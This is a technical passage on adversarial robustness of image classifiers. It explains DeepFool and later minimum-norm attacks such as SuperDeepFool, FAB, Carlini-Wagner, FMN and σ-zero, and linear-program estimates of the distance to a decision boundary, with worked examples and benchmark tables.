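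CleverHans uses the scores, as does *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), which compares defences such as JPEG compression and adversarial training using ten-class DeepFool. Mickisch and colleagues describe the method as linearising the class probabilities. If they also ran it that way, their distances could be too large.

### Other norms

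DeepFool can measure perturbations in another norm if both the choice of rival and the step change. For the ℓp norm with $p > 1$, and with $q = p/(p-1)$, the updates are

$$\hat{l} = \arg\min_{k \ne \hat{k}} \frac{|f'_k|}{\|w'_k\|_q}, \qquad r_i = \frac{|f'_{\hat{l}}|}{\|w'_{\hat{l}}\|_q^q}\, |w'_{\hat{l}}|^{q-1} \odot \mathrm{sign}(w'_{\hat{l}}),$$

where the powers and the product $\odot$ apply entry by entry. Setting $p = 2$ gives back the original step. For ℓ∞, $q$ is 1 and the step becomes

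$$r_i = \frac{|f'_{\hat{l}}|}{\|w'_{\hat{l}}\|_1}\, \mathrm{sign}(w'_{\hat{l}}).$$

Every entry changes by the same amount, as in the fast gradient sign method. But here the formula sets that amount, the gradient is taken of a difference between scores instead of the training loss, and the step can be repeated.

For ℓ1, $q$ is infinite and the general formula can't be used. Polyak and Tremba instead give a step that changes only the entry with the steepest slope, by enough to bring the linear approximation to zero. The table shows the first step from $(1, 0.5)$ for the ellipse in each norm. All three steps cross the boundary, so DeepFool stops after one step in each norm.

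| Norm | Step | Size of the step | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.366 |
| ℓ2 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.447 | 0.350 |
| ℓ∞ | (0.333, 0.333) | 0.333 | 0.272 |

The ℓ1 version works badly on images because it concentrates a large change in a few pixels and often pushes them out of the valid range. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard tested it on VGG-16, an ImageNet network, in *SparseFool* (2018). It fooled the network on almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, or about 19 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. When they clipped the values to between 0 and 255, the success rate fell to 13%. Clipping at every iteration didn't help. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions usually change each pixel too little for clipping to matter much.

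### Mean relative perturbation

To compare whole classifiers, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each perturbation's size by the size of the image and take the average. The mean relative perturbation is

$$\rho_{\mathrm{adv}}(\hat{k}) = \mathbb{E}_x \frac{\Delta(x; \hat{k})}{\|x\|_2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the distribution of inputs and Δ is their name for the ℓ2 distance to the nearest change of label. Since Δ is unknown for a deep network, they estimate the quantity on a test set $\mathcal{D}$ with the perturbations $\hat{r}(x)$ that an attack finds:

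$$\hat\rho_{\mathrm{adv}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\|\hat{r}(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2}.$$

Despite the similar symbol, this differs from $\rho(f, x)$, which is an absolute distance at one input. The estimate cannot be smaller than the true average on the same test set, because each attack distance is an upper bound on the true distance for that input.

Dividing by $\|x\|_2$ makes the result independent of the pixel scale, so it is the same whether pixel values are stored from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1. It also gives dark images more weight. If two images with norms 5 and 20 both have a distance of 1, their relative perturbations are 0.2 and 0.05. A mean relative perturbation therefore can't be converted back into a mean distance without the individual image norms, and it doesn't show how many images have a distance of at most ε.

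The test set includes misclassified images. Mickisch and colleagues found that such images are on average much closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones, so a network with many errors may get a lower mean for that reason alone.

### DeepFool against the two earlier attacks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with Szegedy's L-BFGS attack and with the fast gradient sign method on six networks. The table gives the estimated mean relative perturbation and the time to attack one image. A smaller perturbation means a more effective attack.

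| Network and dataset | Test error | DeepFool | L-BFGS attack | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.20 (110 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 (20 ms) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) | 0.39 (10 ms) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 (180 ms) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) | 0.13 (50 ms) |
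| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 (510 ms) | not run | 0.035 (50 ms) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 (800 ms) | not run | 0.047 (80 ms) |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 times are from a 2015 laptop and the ImageNet times are from a modest graphics card, so only the ratios are still useful. DeepFool was at least 30 times faster than the L-BFGS attack on all four networks tested with both. Its perturbations were also smaller, though by less than 10% on two of the networks. Its main advance over L-BFGS was speed, which made it practical to measure ImageNet networks.

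DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report fewer than four for more recent image classifiers. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so a low count doesn't show that the perturbation is close to the smallest possible. In the ellipse example, starting from $(1, 0.5)$, it needed one iteration, and its perturbation was 28% off the minimum size.

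The gap is wider for the fast gradient sign method, whose perturbations were 3.5 to 25 times larger than DeepFool's, but part of it comes from the experimental setup. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of the images and applied it to every image, including those that needed a much smaller one. DeepFool's figure is an average over perturbations fitted to each image, while the sign method's figure depends on the hardest images among the easiest 90%. If the distances in a test set were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, their mean would be 0.1, but an attack with a single ε would need 0.18 to reach 90% of the images, even with a perfect direction for each one. The experimenters couldn't have required 100%, because on some datasets the sign method failed on some images even with a very large ε.

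Measuring perturbations in the ℓ2 norm also puts the sign method at a disadvantage, because that method changes every pixel by the full ε, which is efficient only in the ℓ∞ norm. A second comparison used the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool and measured each perturbation as the largest pixel change divided by the image's largest pixel value.

| Network and dataset | DeepFool, ℓ∞ | Fast gradient sign, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
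| LeNet, MNIST | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.028 |

On these four networks the ratio is between 3.5 and 5 in ℓ2, but only between 1.9 and 3 in ℓ∞. The 90% rule still applies, so the advantage from better directions is probably smaller than even these lower ratios suggest. DeepFool's values are also low in absolute terms, since 0.008 is about two grey levels in an image whose brightest value is 255.

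The ImageNet results attracted the most attention. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote that a perturbation a thousand times smaller than the image is enough to fool a state-of-the-art network. The values in their table are somewhat larger but of that order, about 1/370 for CaffeNet and 1/530 for GoogLeNet. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) puts the average ℓ2 norm of an ImageNet image at about 50,000 on the 0-to-255 scale. For an image of that norm, CaffeNet's ratio corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 135, or about a third of a grey level per input number if the change is spread evenly over some 150,000 of them. Rounding to whole grey levels would probably erase much of such a perturbation. Its small size shows how close the images were to the decision boundary, but an attacker could still fool the networks by using a slightly larger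 one.

All these figures come from one early attack, and later attacks have found smaller perturbations. The more accurate network had the larger mean relative perturbation on MNIST but the smaller one on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the table doesn't support a simple link between accuracy and robustness.

### Attacks built on DeepFool

DeepFool is fast enough for other algorithms to call it thousands of times. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used it to search for universal perturbations, each a single perturbation $v$ that fools a network on most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images. For each image $x$, if $x + v$ still has the original label, DeepFool computes the small extra change that would flip it. The algorithm adds this change to $v$, then shrinks $v$ if it exceeds a fixed maximum size. With 10,000 training images and a maximum ℓ∞ size of 10 grey levels, the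 perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of ImageNet validation images, depending on the network.

SparseFool, from Modas and colleagues, uses ℓ2 DeepFool to avoid the clipping problem of the ℓ1 version. DeepFool supplies a point near the boundary, and the gradients at that point give the boundary's orientation. SparseFool then treats the boundary as flat and changes the input value with the steepest slope until the image reaches the boundary. If that value reaches the end of its valid range first, SparseFool moves on to the value with the next steepest slope. If the label is still the same at the end, it starts again from the new image. On four ImageNet networks, SparseFool changed the predicted label of all 4,000 test images, and the median share of altered pixels was between 0.14% and 0.29%. A much slower evolutionary search, the one-pixel attack, can find sparser perturbations.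 On one CIFAR-10 network it altered 0.15% of the pixels, while SparseFool altered 1.07%.

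## Attacks that find smaller perturbations than DeepFool

One can check whether a perturbation might be the smallest possible without knowing the minimum length. In ℓ2, the smallest perturbation ends on the decision boundary, because one that crosses the boundary could be shortened and still reach it. It is also perpendicular to the boundary where it ends, because otherwise its end point could be moved along the boundary to a point closer to the original input.

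The second condition holds only where the boundary is smooth and the range of valid pixel values doesn't restrict the perturbation. In a ReLU network, the nearest point can be a corner where two flat pieces of the boundary meet. In the two-class toy classifier at $(0.6, 1)$, $x_2$ can't increase, so the shortest valid perturbation is $(-0.1, 0)$, which is 27° from perpendicular to the boundary.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested DeepFool's perturbations against both conditions, found that they often met neither, and designed an attack called SuperDeepFool to correct this.

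### Two tests of DeepFool

In the first test, they attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. They multiplied each perturbation by a factor γ between 0 and 1 and counted how many of the shortened perturbations still changed the label. If every perturbation ended on the boundary, the count would fall sharply as soon as γ dropped below 1. For DeepFool, it fell sharply only near 0.9. DeepFool's final scaling by 1.02 would explain a drop at 0.98, so most of the excess length comes from steps that overshoot the boundary.

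The second test measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient of the score difference. This gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so the cosine should be 1. The table gives the average cosine for three CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small, early design) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| WRN-28-10 (28 layers, wide) | 0.21 | 0.80 |

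A cosine of 0.14 is an angle of 82°, so by this measure DeepFool's perturbations on ResNet-18 were almost parallel to the boundary. The measure probably overstates the misalignment, because these averages use the gradient at the end of the perturbation, and DeepFool often ends past the boundary, where the gradient may point in a different direction. On a flat boundary, a perturbation with a cosine of 0.21 would be almost five times as long as the shortest one, but the lengths that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured on WRN-28-10 suggest a factor of about three.

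### SuperDeepFool

SuperDeepFool alternates between DeepFool, which finds the boundary, and a projection, which corrects the direction. From the original input $x_0$ it proceeds as follows:

1. Run DeepFool from the current point until the label changes, at some point $\tilde{x}$.
2. Compute $w$, the gradient at $\tilde{x}$ of the new label's score minus the original label's score.
3. Keep only the part of the perturbation that lies along $w$:

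$$x = x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x_0)^\top w}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

4. If $x$ still has the original label, go back to step 1 and continue from $x$. Otherwise stop.

A line search then finds the point on the segment from $x_0$ to $x$ where the label changes. It uses only the network's outputs, so it requires no further gradient computations.

In the ellipse example from the previous section, with $f(x) = x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 - 4$, DeepFool moves from $(1, 0.5)$ by $(0.2, 0.4)$ to $(1.2, 0.9)$, where the gradient is $(2.4, 7.2)$. Projecting this perturbation onto that gradient gives $(0.14, 0.42)$. The new point, $(1.14, 0.92)$, is still outside the ellipse, so SuperDeepFool stops and the line search shortens the perturbation to $(0.111, 0.332)$.

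| Method | Length | Excess over the true distance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, before the factor of 1.02 | 0.447 | 28% |
| DeepFool and projection | 0.443 | 27% |
| DeepFool and line search | 0.353 | 0.9% |
| DeepFool, projection and line search | 0.350 | below 0.01% |

Here the line search accounts for almost all of the reduction in perturbation size, because DeepFool's direction was only 7° from perpendicular. On real networks, the direction can matter much more. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues added a line search to DeepFool on four CIFAR-10 networks, which shortened the perturbations by 15% to 19%. On an ordinarily trained WRN-28-10, the line search reduced DeepFool's perturbation size from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool with a line search reached 0.09. On one network trained on adversarial examples, the relative gap was much narrower, with 1.13 for DeepFool and 1.04 for SuperDeepFool.

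One can vary the number of DeepFool steps and the number of projections that follow them. The table compares these variants on a small CIFAR-10 network.

| DeepFool steps, then projections | Median ℓ2 size | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool alone | 0.15 | 14 |
| 1, then 1 | 0.13 | 22 |
| 1, then 3 | 0.14 | 26 |
| 3, then 1 | 0.11 | 30 |
| until the label changes, then 1 | 0.10 | 32 |

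The last row is the standard version. It uses a little over twice as many gradients as DeepFool and reduces the median perturbation size by a third. Extra projections made the result worse. Each projection multiplies the length of the perturbation by the cosine of its angle with the gradient, so it can move the point back from the boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suspect that several projections in a row undo DeepFool's progress. They also prove that projections alone either make the perturbation parallel to the gradient or shrink it to zero.

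Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation. DeepFool's path from $(0.1, 0)$, near the centre of the ellipse, follows the first axis, and the gradient points along that axis everywhere on the path. The projection therefore changes nothing, and the line search returns $(2, 0)$. This point is on the boundary, and the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary there, but the perturbation is almost twice as long as the shortest one. The points of the ellipse on either side of $(2, 0)$ are closer to the starting point. A small random change to the starting point gives the gradient a component along the second axis, which is one reason for running an attack several times from random starts.

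The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein published in 2020, corrects DeepFool's drift in a different way. At each round FAB linearises the boundary near the current point, as DeepFool does, but it projects both the current point and the original input onto the resulting hyperplane. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections, so every step is biased towards the original input. When FAB finds a point with a changed label, it moves part of the way back to the original input and continues. In the ellipse example, the projection of $(1, 0.5)$ onto the linearised boundary at $(1.2, 0.9)$ is $(1.112, 0.835)$, only 0.353 from the original input. FAB's projections also stay within the range of valid pixel values, so each one requires solving a small optimisation problem and each round takes more computation.

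### Attacks that penalise the size of the perturbation

DeepFool, SuperDeepFool and FAB use the geometry of the boundary. Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack takes an older approach, minimising the size of the perturbation plus a penalty. Carlini and Wagner made this approach work much better in 2016 by changing the penalty, the treatment of pixel limits and the optimiser.

They compared seven penalties, and the most effective one uses the scores directly. Their own attack is targeted; in the untargeted version, the penalty is the lead of the original label $\hat{k}$ over its closest rival, cut off at zero:

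$$h(x') = \max\Big(f_{\hat{k}}(x') - \max_{j \ne \hat{k}} f_j(x'),\; 0\Big).$$

The attack minimises $\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\,h(x')$, where $c$ sets the weight of the penalty. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner write the image as

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh v + 1)$$

and optimise over $v$, which can take any value. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $v$ is

$$G = 2x'(1 - x') \odot \big(2(x' - x) + c\,\nabla h(x')\big).$$

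The first term in the last bracket pulls the image back towards the original, and the second pushes it towards a new label. Clipping the pixels after each step would also keep them valid, but it disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. (The factor $x'(1-x')$ is zero for a pixel that is exactly black or white, so the starting point has to be slightly inside the range.)

The optimiser is Adam, which keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square:

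$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)G, \qquad s \leftarrow \beta_2 s + (1-\beta_2)G^2, \qquad v \leftarrow v - \alpha\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{s}} + \tau}.$$

The squares and the division apply entry by entry, and the hats denote a correction for starting both averages at zero. α is the step size, and τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam gave perturbations of the same quality as plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, but converged much faster.

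A binary search sets $c$, lowering it after a run that changes the label and raising it after a run that fails. For example, at $(0.5, 0.6)$ the two-class toy classifier has a lead of 0.4 with gradient $(2, -1)$. Ignoring the pixel limits, the attack minimises $\|r\|_2^2 + c\max(0.4 + 2r_1 - r_2,\, 0)$. For $c$ below 0.16, the minimum falls short of the boundary, leaving a lead of $0.4 - 2.5c$. For every $c$ of 0.16 or more, the minimum is at exactly $(-0.16, 0.08)$, the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary.

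In theory, then, a large $c$ does no harm here, but in practice it makes gradient descent cross the boundary first and reduce the perturbation only afterwards. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and that with $c$ above 1 it always succeeded but produced larger perturbations. With the smallest $c$ that worked, the perturbation's size was within 5% of the best for any $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

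The attack also has a confidence setting, κ, which replaces the zero in $h$ with −κ and so requires the new label to lead by at least κ. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* points out that with κ = 0 a slight further change can restore the old label. This is a drawback for an attacker, but κ = 0 is better for measuring the distance to the boundary, because any positive κ inflates the estimate.

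The repeated runs make the attack slow. In Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' experiments, it used about 90,000 gradients per CIFAR-10 image. The CleverHans technical report suggests fixing $c$ to save time. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents another attack library, describes a search that stops when $c$ exceeds a set limit.

Two later attacks adjust the weight during a single run. ALMA, by Rony and colleagues (2021), uses an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique for constrained optimisation. It raises the weight while the image keeps its old label and lowers it once the label has changed. The shape of its penalty reduces oscillation between raising and lowering the weight. ALMA typically computes 100 to 1,000 gradients.

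PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent), by Matyasko and Chau (2021), alternates between changing the perturbation to lower the total and changing the weight to raise it. For norms that have no usable gradient, it takes an ordinary gradient step on the penalty, then a "proximal" step, which applies a formula that reduces the norm directly. For ℓ1, the formula moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. With an amount of 0.02, the perturbation $(0.05, -0.01, 0.03)$ becomes $(0.03, 0, 0.01)$. A variant for ℓ2, PDGD, uses ordinary gradient steps throughout.

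An attack can minimise something other than a norm. *MiniFool* (2025), an attack for physics data, measures each change relative to the uncertainty of the measurement it alters, so a large change to a noisy value can count for less than a small change to a precise one. Its results therefore do not estimate ρ in any of the usual norms.

### Attacks that adjust a radius

An attack can also avoid the penalty weight by setting a maximum radius for the perturbation, attacking within it, and then adjusting the radius according to the result. DDN (decoupled direction and norm), by Rony and colleagues (2019), was the first attack to do this at every step. It takes a gradient step to choose a direction and then rescales the perturbation to exactly the current radius. If the label has changed, DDN shrinks the radius by a small percentage; otherwise it increases the radius by the same percentage. DDN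 works only in ℓ2.

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Their attack, FMN, uses the lead of the correct label,

$$L(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x'),$$

which is negative when the classifier is wrong. Each step begins with the current perturbation $r_{k-1}$, the lead $L$ at that point and its gradient $g$. FMN first updates the radius $\varepsilon_k$:

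$$\varepsilon_k = \begin{cases} \|r_{k-1}\|_p + L/\|g\|_q & \text{if } L \ge 0 \text{ and no attempt has succeeded yet,}\\[2pt] \varepsilon_{k-1}(1 + \gamma_k) & \text{if } L \ge 0 \text{ but an earlier attempt succeeded,}\\[2pt] \min\big(\varepsilon_{k-1}(1 - \gamma_k),\ \|r^*\|_p\big) & \text{if } L < 0. \end{cases}$$

Here $r^*$ is the smallest successful perturbation so far and $q$ belongs to the dual norm. The first line is the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary that DeepFool also uses. FMN then updates the perturbation:

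$$r_k = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\Pi_{\varepsilon_k}\big(r_{k-1} - \alpha_k\, g/\|g\|_2\big)\Big).$$

The operator $\Pi$ brings the perturbation back within the radius, and the clipping keeps the pixels valid. In ℓ2, $\Pi$ rescales a perturbation that is too long; in ℓ∞ it cuts off each entry at $\pm\varepsilon_k$; in ℓ0 it keeps only the $\varepsilon_k$ largest entries. Both γ and the step size α shrink over the $K$ steps along a cosine curve,

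$$\gamma_k = \gamma_K + \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma_0 - \gamma_K)\big(1 + \cos(k\pi/K)\big),$$

so the radius swings widely at first and settles later. The attack returns $r^*$. For an image that the classifier already gets wrong, it returns zero.

On the ellipse, FMN starts like DeepFool. The first radius from $(1, 0.5)$ is 0.447, and with a step size of 1 the first perturbation is $(0.2, 0.4)$. This changes the label, so with γ = 0.05 the radius shrinks to 0.425. The next gradient step turns the perturbation to $(0.152, 0.397)$, closer to the best direction. After five reductions the radius is 0.346, which is below the true distance of 0.350, so the perturbation no longer changes the label and the radius grows. The point then keeps crossing the boundary in smaller and smaller steps.

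According to Pintor and colleagues, FMN works outside ℓ2 because of how it differs from DDN. DDN always rescales the perturbation to the exact radius, which hinders the search in sparse norms, while FMN only shortens perturbations that are too long. FMN also uses the difference between scores instead of the training loss, which can flatten out when the network is confident. In their experiments, FMN matched the best ℓ2 attacks and beat the earlier ones in the other three norms on perturbation size and speed. *HO-FMN* (2024) adds an automatic search for FMN's settings and starts from an unlimited radius, so that the radius doesn't restrict the first steps.

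The newest attack of this kind is APGD_min, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in 2026. It adapts auto-projected gradient descent (APGD), a strong fixed-budget attack that normally needs a separate run for each ε. APGD_min takes its first radius from the linear estimate and then shrinks or expands it for each image, as FMN does. Like APGD, it can halve the step size at set checkpoints and restart from the best adversarial example so far. The step size also changes in proportion to the radius. The ℓ1 version moves only a small share of the pixels at each step and projects exactly onto the set of perturbations that satisfy both the radius and the pixel limits.

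FMN, DDN and APGD_min all control the length of a step separately from the length of the gradient. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations in AttackBench and found that nearly all the most effective ones do this, and that none of the top attacks keeps its step size constant. In DeepFool, by contrast, a small gradient produces a long step.

### Sparse perturbations

Counting changed pixels poses a special problem for gradient methods, because the count stays the same under small changes and then jumps. σ-zero, by Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), replaces the count with a smooth approximation. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives one common form, though σ-zero uses a different formula:

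$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(1 - e^{-r_i^2/(2\sigma^2)}\Big).$$

With σ = 0.01, a change of 0.05 counts as almost exactly 1 and a change of 0.001 counts as 0.005. Every term now has a gradient, which pushes small changes towards zero. As σ gets smaller, the sum approaches the true count, but the gradient vanishes for all but the tiniest changes. σ-zero minimises its smooth count together with the classification loss. After every step, it sets changes below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the image fools the classifier and falls when it doesn't.

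Penalty methods can also work without smoothing. *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained $\ell_0$-sparse optimization problems* (2025) attacked 100 MNIST images with a penalty method that changed about 11 pixels on average, compared with 17 for a simpler proximal method. The test did not include σ-zero, so it provides little evidence about whether the penalty method finds sparser perturbations than σ-zero.

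ℓ1 attacks tend to put large changes on a few pixels, as the ℓ1 version of DeepFool does. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited the change to any single value but kept the total ℓ1 budget the same. They tested three attacks, including FMN and APGD, on six combinations of dataset and ordinarily trained network. In all 18 cases, a limit of 32 grey levels or fewer preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. However, the limit had to be applied at every step of the attack. Clipping only the finished perturbation lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points, because the attack could not then spread the change over other pixels.

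### Which attacks find the smallest perturbations

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared SuperDeepFool with five of these attacks under the ℓ2 norm. Each cell of the table gives the median perturbation size and, in brackets, the number of gradients per image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | MNIST, provably robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
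| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) | 5.31 (43) |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) | fooled 4.6% of images |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) | 1.46 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) | 3.34 (10,000) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) | 1.34 (1,000) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) | 1.26 (1,000) |
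| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) | 1.37 (52) |

DeepFool's median is between 1.7 and 4.2 times the smallest one in each column, so its distances are loose upper bounds on ρ. On the CIFAR-10 network, part of the gap comes from the line search, which SuperDeepFool has and the DeepFool baseline apparently lacks. (The paper also gives two different medians for DeepFool on this type of network, 0.26 here and 0.19 in its test of the line search.)

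The newer attacks mostly differ little in the size of the perturbations they find. Because the sizes are given to only two decimals, 0.09 and 0.10 could be almost equal or differ by more than 20%. SuperDeepFool has a clearer advantage in speed, since it needs between a quarter and a half of ALMA's gradients on the first three networks. However, it stops as soon as it meets its own criterion, so more computation can't improve its answer. ALMA can use extra steps, and on the MNIST network it found perturbations 8% smaller with about twenty times the computation. FMN's median there is also below SuperDeepFool's, but FMN failed on 11% of the images, and leaving those out would lower its median. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, all six attacks had medians between 1.34 and 1.37.

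SuperDeepFool also has an ℓ∞ version, which adapts the projection to that norm. On two robust CIFAR-10 networks, its median perturbations were 0.019 and 0.027, compared with 0.024 and 0.035 for FMN and 0.031 and 0.043 for DeepFool.

The attack's inventors reported these numbers, so comparisons across many attacks are stronger evidence. The next table compares the top attacks in AttackBench with a combination of attacks that Scionis and colleagues assembled in 2026. They distributed 12,000 queries (forward or backward passes) per image, giving them to whichever attack most improved the result per query on 17 robust networks.

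| Norm | Best single attack in AttackBench | Largest share of the 12,000 queries in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | σ-zero, 71% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD on CIFAR-10, APGD on ImageNet | APGD_min, 75% |
| ℓ2 | DDN (level with APGD on CIFAR-10) | PDGD, 51% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD, run against several target labels | APGD_min, 63% |

The share of queries each attack receives is an imperfect ranking, because an excellent attack gets none if another finds the same perturbations. DDN received no queries in 2026, although it had led in ℓ2. Still, σ-zero is clearly the strongest attack in ℓ0, and APGD_min is probably the best single choice in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. It is unclear which attack is strongest in ℓ2, because PDGD, ALMA and APGD_min all contribute to the combination, and Scionis and colleagues did not include SuperDeepFool among the candidates.

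## Estimating the distance with a linear program

DeepFool and its successors follow gradients to move an input step by step. In the paper that defined pointwise robustness, Bastani and colleagues instead wrote the network as a list of equations and inequalities and used a standard solver to find a nearby input with a different label. The method works for networks made of ReLUs and similar piecewise linear units.

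### The network as constraints

The unknowns are the entries of the perturbed input $x'$ and the output of every layer. Three kinds of constraint connect them:

- A linear layer gives one equality per unit, $z = w^\top v + b$, where $v$ holds the outputs of the layer before. Convolutional layers have the same form.
- A ReLU with input $z$ and output $v$ gives an either-or condition: either $z \le 0$ and $v = 0$, or $z \ge 0$ and $v = z$.
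- The new label $\ell$ gives one inequality per rival class, $f_\ell(x') \ge f_k(x')$.

Bastani and colleagues prove that an input satisfies all of these exactly when the network gives it the label $\ell$, counting ties in favour of $\ell$. To find the smallest ℓ∞ distance to such an input, one adds an unknown $t$ with $-t \le x'_i - x_i \le t$ for every entry $i$, and minimises $t$. The smallest result over all labels other than the current one is ρ.

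Without the either-or conditions, this would be a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear equalities and inequalities. Solvers handle very large linear programs because the set of allowed points is convex, meaning that any point between two allowed points is also allowed. A ReLU breaks convexity because it allows the pairs $(z, v) = (-1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ but not their midpoint $(0, 0.5)$, since its output at 0 is 0.

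One could choose one side of every either-or condition, solve the resulting linear program, and repeat for every combination of choices. But $N$ ReLUs have $2^N$ combinations, which is more than $10^{30}$ for 100 ReLUs. Many of these are impossible (the six-ReLU network of Stargalla and colleagues has 64 combinations but only seven regions), but there is no simple way to tell which. Bastani and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Mixed-integer programming can solve the same constraints exactly, but only for fairly small networks.

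### Fixing every ReLU

Bastani and colleagues make the problem tractable by considering a single combination, the one that holds at the original input. They run the network on $x$, record which ReLUs are on, and require each one to stay in that state. For a ReLU whose input at $x$ is $z$, the constraints on its new input $z'$ and output $v'$ become

$$\begin{cases} z' \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ v' = 0 & \text{if } z \le 0,\\ z' \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ v' = z' & \text{if } z > 0. \end{cases}$$

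Inactive units output zero, and active units output their input. The preprint and conference version of the paper by Bastani and colleagues both swap these two outputs, although a reviewer had remarked that the conditions looked switched. The error is almost certainly in the typesetting and not the method, because the either-or condition printed just above it is correct. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) also gives the constraints correctly.

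All the constraints are now linear, and they confine the search to the region around $x$ in which the network is linear. Limits on pixel values are also linear inequalities, so adding them doesn't change the type of problem. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) points out that the same approach gives a linear program for the ℓ1 norm and a convex quadratic program for ℓ2.

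### An example with two ReLUs

Take a classifier with one input number and two classes, and let the lead of the current label over the other be

$$L(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x + 10) - 9 - 4\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 1).$$

At $x = 0.5$ the first ReLU has input 10.5 and is on, and the second has input −0.5 and is off, so the lead is $10.5 - 9 = 1.5$. Both ReLUs stay in these states when $x'$ is between −10 and 1, where the lead is $x' + 1$. The linear program finds the point in this interval closest to 0.5 at which the lead is zero or less. That point is −1, so the program returns a distance of 1.5.

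With only two ReLUs, we can also check the other combinations by hand.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs | Lead | Nearest change of label | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | −10 to 1 | $x + 1$ | −1 | 1.5 |
| on | on | 1 and above | $5 - 3x$ | 5/3 | 1.167 |
| off | off | −10 and below | −9 | −10 | 10.5 |
| off | on | none | | | |

The true distance is 1.167. The lead rises to the right of 0.5, reaching 2 at $x = 1$, where the second ReLU switches on, and then falls three times as fast. The nearest change of label lies beyond this bend, outside the region that the linear program searches, so the program's answer is 29% too large.

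DeepFool makes the same error. The gradient at 0.5 is 1, so DeepFool steps left by 1.5 and lands on the boundary at −1. It then multiplies the step by 1.02, which makes the distance 1.53. The gradient at 0.5 doesn't show that the lead falls sharply on the other side of the bend.

### Adding constraints only when needed

A network has one inequality of the form $z' \le 0$ or $z' \ge 0$ for every ReLU, and most of them turn out not to matter. Bastani and colleagues therefore leave the inequalities out at first:

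1. Solve the linear program with only the equalities.
2. Check the solution against all the inequalities.
3. If it violates any, add those to the program and solve again. Otherwise stop.

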